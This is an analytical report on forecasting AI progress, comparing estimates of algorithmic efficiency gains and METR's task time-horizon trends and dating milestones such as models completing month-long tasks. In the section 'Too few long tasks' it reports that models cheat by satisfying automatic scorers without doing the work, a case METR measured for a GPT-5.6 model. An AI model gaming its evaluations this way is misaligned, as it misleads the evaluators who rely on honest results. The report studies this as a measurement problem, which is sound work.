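Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which inventions produced these savings. By their reading of the 2024 study, language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small transformers, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

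Most of the improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. A modern transformer with all the tested improvements needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the older design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separately measured gains would have given 21.7, so the gains partly overlapped. Including published estimates for better data, networks that use only some of their parameters for each word, and better ways of splitting text raised the total to about 76, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

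The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grew because its loss fell faster as compute increased.

If this pattern continues up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the researchers take as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, moving from an LSTM to an early transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data reduces it by another factor of 3.7. Developers were advised in 2020 to increase model size faster than data, but in 2022 another group found that the two should grow equally. The remaining inventions add a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The first two changes account for 88 per cent of this gain on a logarithmic scale.

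Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 2.1-fold a year and compare it with 2.83-fold in the 2024 study. But the two rates cover different lengths of time. A 22,000-fold gain takes 9.6 years at 2.83-fold a year, while a 3,360-fold gain takes 10.9 years at 2.1-fold. If the 22,000-fold gain also took 10.9 years, its rate would be 2.5-fold a year. The two studies therefore differ more in how they explain past progress than in how fast they estimate it was.

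Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the researchers had to extend the trend by about five orders of magnitude to reach the budgets they describe. An earlier version of the analysis, which went up to 10^23 FLOP, gave a total gain of over 20,000. The revised total is about a sixth of that, partly because it uses a smaller budget. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as thoroughly as transformers. But when the researchers varied the difference between the two scaling exponents by 25 per cent either way, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

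If the pattern holds, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same type of transformer every year with a larger budget. The transformer's efficiency improves by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. The developer has invented nothing, so the 63 per cent comes entirely from using more compute on a design that makes better use of it than an LSTM does.

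A developer with a small compute budget would see much less of this progress. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 20-fold in ten years, which means the compute needed halves every 28 months. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given a 32-fold gain.

Evidence from recent models is weaker. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tests whether extra compute raised scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, by more in later periods than in late 2022 and 2023. The estimated changes were all positive, but none was statistically significant. This is a fair reason to doubt that every new method favours large budgets, but it is little evidence about the move from LSTMs to transformers, which happened years earlier. Gundlach and colleagues also found that early and modern transformers scaled almost identically.

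The dispute matters most if compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a system only as long as it has enough training compute to use them. If compute stays constant, capability eventually stops rising, however good the algorithms become. In the 2024 equation, efficiency instead keeps improving at the same rate even when compute is constant. The economics paper calls the evidence against the usual model conclusive, which is too strong for results that depend on extrapolating from very small networks.

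### Sixfold a year, from benchmark scores

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used tests of ability instead of loss. Individual benchmarks are a poor basis for long trends because models soon get nearly everything right, so the paper combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. On this scale, a model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and more as its capability rises further.

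They then related capability to the compute used in training:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three Meta families: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The models in each family had the same training recipe, so differences between them should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a year's rise with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute.

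The calculation is very sensitive to k, which is estimated from only twelve models. The estimated yearly saving is 5-fold using Llama, 4-fold using Llama 2 and 20-fold using Llama 3.1. When extra compute appears to help less, the equation attributes more of the improvement to better methods. The researchers doubted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to discard it. Across the three families, the uncertainty ranges from no saving to 50-fold a year.

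The estimate also depends on the choice of models. The sixfold rate comes from tracking the most capable models, some of which may owe their lead to a large budget more than to good methods. When the researchers tracked the models with the best methods instead, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40. Both results assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. The researchers acknowledge that this may be wrong, but they didn't have enough data to check.

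Epoch AI estimates a lower rate from a simpler comparison, with efficiency improving 2- to 5-fold a year. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model, took about the same compute to train, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. One pair of models isn't enough to establish the rate, but this estimate doesn't depend on the Llama families.

Threefold and sixfold may be estimates of much the same quantity, since their intervals overlap almost completely once the 2024 interval is widened. The two studies also cover different years, and the newer one includes some of the gains from post-training. Epoch AI's review puts the gain from early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, at about tenfold on some benchmarks. Progress could have accelerated between the two studies, but the estimates aren't precise enough to show it.

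### Catching up with an existing model

The fastest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Unlike the other estimates, it measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of several capability levels, the paper identifies the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those models gives the rate of decline.

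The compute figures come from Epoch AI and the capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark. For models released from 2023 to 2025, the median slope was a 16-fold reduction in compute a year. A weighted average of the slopes gave roughly 60-fold, but the analyst chose the weights by judgement. MIRI's overall estimate for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

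This method needs no equation for how compute produces capability, but each line is based on only a few models, so one early model that used too much compute can make the slope absurdly steep. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that saving every month for a year would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 244 million. It is more likely that Grok 4 used a lot of compute for its ability.

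Leaving out Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16-fold, so outliers don't explain the whole result. The median is the safer figure because a single steep line hardly affects it.

Ho, Denain and their co-authors had already tried a similar method as a check on their main result. According to the table in Epoch AI's review, it gave a central estimate of 10-fold a year, with values from 2 to 400. That is much closer to MIRI's median than 6 and 60 suggest. The two groups disagree mainly about how far to trust a direct count of models, which MIRI made its main method and the benchmark study treated as less reliable than the calculation based on Llama.

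Catch-up rates count only training compute, so they can also understate the total compute a model uses. A reasoning model may match an older model with less training compute but use far more for each answer. This still saves compute overall for someone who needs only a few answers, but the extra compute per answer could outweigh the training savings for a company serving millions of people.

### Distillation, data and tests

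Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one, explains much of the difference between catching up and advancing the frontier. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with only 3 per cent of the training compute. The 3 per cent figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

Whether to count this saving depends on the question. A government estimating how soon a small company could match today's best model should include distillation, because the company can learn from the existing model. A laboratory trying to build a more capable model than any in existence has no better model to learn from. Ho and colleagues therefore left distilled models out of their 2025 analysis of the frontier, while the catch-up estimate includes them. The resulting rates measure different things and shouldn't be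 averaged. The separation is imperfect, because developers don't always disclose which models they distilled.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the progress is algorithmic. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that forecasters use "algorithmic progress" for any improvement that compute doesn't explain, and that most of it comes from better data. Epoch AI finds this plausible in its review. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the newer model's methods about a million times more efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain that.

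Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by training models with every combination of seven public recipes and seven public collections of text, released between 2019 and 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the newest from a much larger part of the web, filtered by a program trained to recognise useful text. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

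Together, the newest recipe and text improved efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years, compared with the 44-fold gain found by multiplying these factors. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a separate effect for each recipe and each collection explained 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. However, an additive pattern in test scores doesn't guarantee that savings in compute will multiply. The smaller combined gain resembles what Gundlach and colleagues found when they combined improvements to the network.

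Patel and Han's rate of 1.57-fold a year is also well below threefold. They tested small models on fairly easy questions. All their recipes used transformers, so the experiment excluded the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers, along with any gains from synthetic data, post-training and new ways of splitting text into tokens. Patel and Han suggest that large models may benefit less from careful filtering because they have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. If so, the 12-fold gain from data would be smaller for frontier models, while improvements that let developers train larger networks would matter more.

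The source of the gains affects how long they can last. Most of the text in this experiment came from filtering the same stock of web pages, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed stock by filtering it. Synthetic data might replace filtered web text, but the experiment didn't test that. A forecaster who extends the historical rate for a decade assumes that new sources of improvement will appear when this one runs out.

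Training on data chosen to resemble benchmark questions can also exaggerate progress, because a model's scores can then rise faster than its usefulness in ordinary work. This affects estimates based on benchmark scores more than the 2024 study, which measured how well models predict ordinary text. Epoch AI's review treats it as a reason to doubt fast estimates only slightly more, because models transfer some of what they learn to other tasks. Nobody has measured how much of the 6-fold or 16-fold rate comes from this effect.

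All these measurements count operations, so they miss gains from software that lets a chip perform the same operations faster. Gundlach looked for such gains in a contest to train a small model as quickly as possible, described in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. From 2024 to 2026, they made training only about 1.1 times faster, and nearly all the remaining improvement came from needing fewer operations. But the contest began with highly optimised software, so these gains could have been much larger in earlier years.

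### Dating a thousandfold saving

Suppose the milestone is the year when developers can train a system as capable as today's best with a thousandth of the compute. The waiting-time formula gives these dates, counted from October 2026:

| Measurement | Yearly saving | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments, fixed budget of 10^16 FLOP | 1.35-fold | 23.1 years | Late 2049 |
| Public recipes and data, fixed budget of 10^19 FLOP | 1.57-fold | 15.3 years | Early 2042 |
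| Small experiments, extended to growing budgets | 2.1-fold | 9.3 years | Early 2036 |
| Published language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 6.3 years | Early 2033 |
| Benchmark scores at the frontier | 6-fold | 3.9 years | Mid-2030 |
| Catch-up, median | 16-fold | 2.5 years | Early 2029 |
| Catch-up, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.7 years | Mid-2028 |

For comparison, the fastest halving time Cotra's colleague drew from Grace's review of six older fields was 13 months, which would give 10.8 years.

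The milestone is about matching an existing capability, so the catch-up rates fit it best. Using them still means assuming that a pattern from about two years of data will continue and that today's best system will be as easy to copy as earlier ones. MIRI's interval of 2- to 200-fold gives waits from 10 years down to 1.3 years, a far wider range than the ten-month gap between the waits from its median and its weighted average.

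The 2.1-fold rate is a poor guide to this milestone, even though the date it gives looks reasonable. Some of that growth comes from larger training budgets, which increase the transformer's advantage over an LSTM. A developer who already uses transformers and only wants to match today's best system won't save compute just because others train larger models. Saving compute would require a new method, better data or a way to learn from the existing system.

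The two slowest rows describe developers with tiny budgets and are not forecasts for the frontier. But they show how slow measured progress could become if budgets stopped growing and most improvements depended on scale. Someone who expects computing power to become scarce has more reason to give these rates weight than someone who expects budgets to keep growing.

Published summaries often leave out these differences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a saving of 2- to 6-fold a year, based on a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses laws that regulate AI by training compute, gives a single historical range of 3- to 60-fold. The first range reflects uncertainty about roughly one quantity. The second combines a rate for pre-training with a rate for catching up, so its midpoint doesn't describe either rate.

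In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate that algorithms make running a finished model (inference) about three times as efficient each year. The usual estimate for training is also about threefold a year, so the two can easily be confused. To get their figure, Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell, used only open models to reduce the effect of competition, and divided by the fall in hardware prices.

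*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, compares this result, a halving time of 7½ months, with the 8-month halving time for training and a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about fourfold a year, which implies 6 months. The post argues that the three agree by coincidence, because two concern training and the third concerns inference, where it attributes the gains mostly to distillation. Anyone who treated them as independent confirmations would be too confident in a halving time of about 7 months.

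Separating the different quantities leaves two real disagreements among researchers. The first is how much of the progress at the frontier comes from a steady supply of new methods and how much from a few methods that work better at scale. The second is whether a handful of models is enough to measure the speed of catching up. Epoch AI's review gives a best guess of 10-fold a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. At those rates, reaching the thousandfold milestone would take 3 years, with a range from 1.8 to 10.

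### Lu's scaling-law model

The dates above assume that developers want the same result for less compute. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, instead considers how much the result improves when efficiency rises and resources stay the same. Like many conventional forecasts, the model compares a two-year doubling time with a shorter observed one, but the doubling time affects the date less than in the usual formula.

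Lu starts from a scaling law for pre-training. Some loss is unavoidable because even a perfect model can't predict every next word. The rest, called excess loss, is proportional to C^(−κ), where C is compute and κ is a constant that Lu sets at 0.063. Doubling the compute reduces excess loss by only 4.3 per cent. Reducing it by 30 per cent takes 288 times as much compute.

C is logical compute, Lu's term for the work a standard version of the model would require. Better hardware, shorter number formats and more efficient software let developers do more of this work with the same physical resources. If efficiency doubles β times a year, then after t years a fixed yearly budget provides 2^(βt) times as much logical compute as at the start.

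Lu adds up the compute from all those years. If the starting amount is one year's worth, the total after t years is 1 + (2^(βt) − 1)/(β ln 2) times the starting amount. Applying the scaling law to this total gives X(t), the share of the original excess loss that remains:

X(t) = (1 + (2^(βt) − 1)/(β ln 2))^(−κ)

One scenario uses β = 0.5, a doubling every two years as in Moore's law. The other uses β = 0.75, the 16-month doubling that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers. Solving the equation for X = 0.7 gives 13.3 years in the slower scenario and 9.6 in the faster one. Without efficiency gains, compute would accumulate at a constant pace and the same reduction would take 287 years.

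Efficiency takes 1.5 times as long to double in the slower scenario, but the wait is only 1.38 times as long. The longer wait lets more years of spending contribute to total compute, so efficiency has to grow only 100-fold (6.6 doublings), compared with 150-fold (7.2 doublings) in the faster scenario.

The choice of rate matters least for small improvements, because most of the extra compute then comes from continued spending. For larger ones, the last few years supply nearly all the compute and the ratio approaches 1.5:

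| Excess loss remaining | Compute needed | Wait at β = 0.5 | Wait at β = 0.75 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5-fold | 2.6 years | 2.3 years | 1.17 |
| 70% | 288-fold | 13.3 years | 9.6 years | 1.38 |
| 50% | 60,000-fold | 28.7 years | 19.9 years | 1.44 |

This calculation treats compute from every year as if one model could use all of it. But developers train new models over months, and much of the compute spent on older models does not help the next one. If each model could use only one year's compute, the waits for 70 per cent would be 16.3 and 10.9 years, and their ratio would be exactly 1.5.

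The assumption of a constant yearly budget departs further from what has happened in AI. Genewein and colleagues, cited in the first section, put growth in hardware spending at 2.5-fold a year. If the resources in Lu's model grew that quickly, excess loss would fall to 70 per cent in 4.7 years in the slower scenario and 4.2 years in the faster one. The difference between the scenarios would shrink from almost four years to six months. Assuming constant spending therefore delays both dates and overstates how much the dispute over efficiency would matter during a spending boom.

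Lu's two rates can also apply at the same time, because Moore's rate describes hardware and the 16-month rate describes algorithms. Together they double efficiency every 9.6 months, which would cut the wait to 6.4 years even with constant spending. That is shorter than in either of Lu's scenarios. Lu notes that different parts of AI development improve at different speeds. In one example from the paper, the cost of running a model of fixed ability fell 280-fold in two years, which corresponds to 4.1 doublings a year, but Lu warns that this figure isn't directly comparable with the rate for image classifiers.

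The answer depends even more on κ. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for their small transformers, and they cite 0.154 from an earlier study with different data. With 0.093, excess loss falls to 70 per cent after only a 46-fold increase in compute, which takes 8.1 years at Moore's rate and 6.2 years at the faster one. Raising κ from 0.063 to 0.093 brings the slower date forward by more than five years, compared with less than four for shortening the doubling time from 24 to 16 months.

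## The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures what AI systems can do, whereas compute prices and algorithmic efficiency describe what developers put into them. Its researchers time skilled people on software and research tasks, give AI models the same tasks, and estimate each model's task time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. This horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to more than five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

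Forecasters extrapolate this growth to predict when AI will reach milestones such as the first model that can do a month's work. METR's figures support doubling times from 89 to 197 days, depending on which years a forecaster includes.

### From human times to a trend line

METR paid people extra for speed or success, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of its method. People failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Models have no time limit and fail only by submitting a wrong answer.

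METR then fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. If b is 1, the model completes a third of tasks twice as long as its horizon and four-fifths of tasks a quarter as long. A forecaster who wants 80 per cent reliability would have to wait for two more doublings of the horizon.

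METR plots the time horizons of the leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put at about seven months over the previous six years.

A consistent error in the human times would not change this slope, because it would scale every model's time horizon by the same factor. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for failed human attempts, tasks that few people tried, and tasks whose length METR had guessed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version.

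The horizons themselves were less certain. Allowing for failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or eight months on METR's slowest trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would be underestimating the growth.

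### Three periods and three doubling times

In January 2026 METR released a new version of its estimates, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. It gave doubling times for three periods, all ending with the models of late 2025:

| Start of period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
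| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

The reason to use the long period is that a single unusual year or model affects it less. The trend since 2024 rests on a handful of models, so extrapolating it may treat one improvement in training methods as a permanent rate of growth. The twelve quarters of AI chip sales pose the same risk because they mostly captured one change of chip generation.

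But the long trend combines scores from two sets of tasks. METR didn't run any model from before 2023 on the new set, so the trend line uses old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and new scores for everything later. The line also fits slightly less well than the original did. If growth sped up around 2024, a single line from 2019 averages two rates, and a forecaster has little reason to expect the average to continue.

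Other measures partly support the idea that growth sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics. In those fields a computer can check the answer, so developers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that pass the check. Epoch AI found no acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, but had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

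The recent rate is a reasonable guide to the checkable software tasks that make up most of METR's set, and a weaker guide to other work. It will also overestimate future progress if it depends on compute growth that developers can't sustain.

AI may also be speeding up its own development, which would favour the recent rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this, and press accounts of it mention a possible doubling of the pace of progress. Outsiders can't check the finding properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

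The new tasks account for part of the faster growth. With them, METR's horizon estimates fell by 35 and 57 per cent for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55 and 11 per cent for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which makes the trend line steeper. Between the GPT-4 of March 2023 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 170 days on the old estimates and every 150 on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It also changed the software that runs the tests, but that had a smaller effect.

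METR notes that the new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, is within the old confidence interval, but it is only two days above the lower limit. The interval is also supposed to cover the change from switching to an entirely new set of tasks, and the old and new sets overlap heavily. Since a partial revision moved the estimate almost to the limit, the real uncertainty is probably wider than the interval.

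A different definition of the horizon changes the rate even more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. By that measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50 per cent horizon over the same period. The new horizon is the task length at which the human and AI success curves cross. If they cross at a shallow angle, a small improvement in the model moves the crossing point a long way, so this rate is also more sensitive to errors in the curves.

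### Dating a one-month task

A working month is about 167 hours. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, so the horizon has to grow 31-fold to reach a month, which takes 4.97 doublings. If we count from that release, the horizon would reach a month in July 2028 on the trend since 2019, in September 2027 on the trend since 2023, and in February 2027 on the trend since 2024.

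The slowest and fastest trends give dates almost 18 months apart, and uncertainty about Opus 4.5's time horizon doesn't close the gap. METR's 95 per cent interval for that horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The two ends of the interval give dates of January 2029 and December 2027 on the long trend, and April 2027 and October 2026 on the recent one. The growth rate therefore matters more here than the starting level, unlike in AI Impacts' forecast of human-level hardware.

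METR's researchers made a similar calculation in 2025 and got 2027 on a recent trend and 2029 to 2030 on a longer one. One of them defended the choice of scenarios in a comment on the Alignment Forum version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They had considered a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, but they would have had to guess how much faster each doubling is. The researcher thought the two existing dates already "roughly bracketed our uncertainty", which is how forecasters use a two-scenario range. The models of 2026 offered an early test of that range.

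### The first models of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, ten weeks after Opus 4.5. METR measured its time horizon at about 12 hours, compared with the 6.9 hours predicted by the long trend and the 9.4 hours predicted by the recent trend.

For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March, the two trends predicted about 8 and 14 hours. METR reported "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

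Both models did better than either trend predicted, which favours the faster trend, but the evidence is weak. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, includes both predictions. For Mythos Preview, the long trend's prediction falls just below the interval, but it would reach the lower end, 8.5 hours, by early April. The result therefore depends on whether a forecaster dates the model by its evaluation or a few weeks later.

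METR also corrected its statistical model in March 2026, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, so the January starting point is not strictly comparable with the later measurements. If the correction took the full 20 per cent off Opus 4.5, the predictions for Opus 4.6 would fall to 5.5 and 7.6 hours, further below the measured 12 hours. AI would then reach one-month tasks two months later on the long trend and one month later on the recent one.

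David Rein of METR warned readers not to take the new values literally: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes him and concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. That is a fair reading of the Opus 4.6 result alone, but METR's data already showed the faster rate since 2024 before this model appeared.

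### Cotra's forecast and its revision

Ajeya Cotra, whose Biological Anchors model had assumed too slow a rate of algorithmic progress, faced the same choice between trends in January 2026. She forecast the longest 50 per cent time horizon any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

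Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* because Opus 4.6 had already reached half her median with ten months to go. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally and relied more on the results for individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

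Extending METR's January trends from Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026 gives 22 hours on the long trend, 45 on the trend since 2023 and 124 on the trend since 2024. Cotra's first median was close to the slowest of these and her revision close to the fastest. She had allowed for a faster trend by adding only a few hours to the slow one, and even her 80th percentile was below the predictions from both shorter periods. She could have seen this from the old tasks too, since their trend since 2024 leads to about 62 hours.

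Cotra, who had joined METR by then, also doubts that the horizon will keep its meaning for very long tasks. People can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among several workers, but they can split most month-long software projects into parts. If every long project were a collection of shorter ones, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. The measured horizon would then rise sharply without a matching increase in ability.

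She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a project is hard. Splitting a six-month project so cleanly that workers need no wider context might take two months. A colleague suggested instead measuring the calendar time a large team would need. Team time and solo time have been similar for the tasks METR has used so far, but they could diverge quickly as tasks get longer. The one-month milestone lies in the range where that might happen, so assuming a constant doubling time is riskier there than it was for tasks of a few hours.

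### Too few long tasks

METR can measure a model's horizon well only if the model fails many tasks. When it passes nearly every task, the fitted curve crosses 50 per cent beyond most of the data, and small changes in a few results move the crossing a long way. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less.

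The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the length of the rest. The revision narrowed the uncertainty for Opus 4.5, whose upper limit fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The measurement for Opus 4.6 was too imprecise to separate the two trends, because its upper limit was more than twelve times the lower one, while the trends' predictions for that model differed by a factor of only 1.4.

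Adding longer tasks to a benchmark is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of work, and that their pay alone could easily exceed a million dollars. This cost doubles whenever the tasks double in length, which would happen about four times a year on the recent trend.

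Models can also cheat by satisfying an automatic scorer without doing the work, which makes their horizons harder to measure. METR had already removed or rewritten some tasks that models could exploit this way. In June 2026 it reported three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on whether it counted the attempts in which the model cheated as successes, counted them as failures, or left them out. It did not consider the results robust. With so few long tasks, this choice can have a large effect on the horizon, and none of the three results shows what the model could have done without cheating.

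### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR followed up in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported evaluations of newer models. The update included more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

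Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. (He and Newsroom America both describe the original chart as showing a doubling every four months, but METR's 2025 figure was seven.)

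If a working week is 40 hours, Astra can be set beside the two earlier models. The predictions all start from Opus 4.5 in November 2025:

| Model | Trend since 2019 | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2024 | Reported horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 6.9 hours | 7.9 hours | 9.4 hours | About 12 hours |
| Mythos Preview, March 2026 | About 8 hours | About 10 hours | About 14 hours | At least 16 hours |
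| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 14 hours | 24 hours | 49 hours | About 40 hours |

The length of tasks Astra can complete is almost three times what the long trend predicts and slightly below what the recent trend predicts. After ten months, the two predictions are far enough apart for this comparison to be informative, and it suggests a growth rate near the fast end of METR's January table.

However, the 40-hour figure is rounded, second-hand, and based on a new set of tasks. If Astra's horizon is twice as long on the new tasks as it would have been on the January set, the comparable value would be 20 hours, which is closer to the long trend. An earlier, smaller revision of the tasks changed GPT-5's horizon by more than half.

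If Astra's reported horizon is right, models would also reach one-month tasks sooner. Going from 40 to 167 hours takes about two more doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach 167 hours in April 2027. Even if growth immediately slowed to a doubling every 196.5 days, they would reach it in October 2027, about nine months earlier than at the same rate starting from Opus 4.5. The slow scenario for 2028 can now hold only if growth becomes slower than the trend since 2019 or Astra's reported horizon is too long.

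On the same path, with a 110-day doubling time, the horizon would reach about 85 hours by the end of 2026. This is more than twice the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast but less than the 100 hours in her revision.

### Checkable tasks and real work

All these dates are for tasks with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so unrealistic, and the sample of people so small and biased, that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. METR itself had already listed many of the ways its tasks differ from real work. They involve no other people or agents, seldom require the model to conserve a limited resource, and rarely penalise mistakes.

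Horizons on artificial tasks can still show how quickly models improve at those tasks, so Witkin goes too far in dismissing the measure for this reason. But a forecaster who reads "a one-month task" as "a month of someone's job" is forecasting a different milestone.

METR's November results suggest that the difference is large. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Ratings like these don't give a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

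OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on its own research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The kind of work mattered as much as the length. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

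In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that METR's trend badly overstates what AI can do in practice. He estimates that models are 80 per cent reliable on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He corrected the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The benchmark trend implies task lengths 33 times his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times his estimate for Google.

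Part of that gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the problem, and a specialist who knows it well might be up to ten times faster. Naam also compares the companies' data with a benchmark horizon predicted from other test scores rather than one METR measured. Still, a 33-fold gap is five doublings, so even if the length of tasks AI can complete grew as fast in real work as on the benchmark, it would reach any given length 15 months later on the recent trend and 2.7 years later on the long-term trend.

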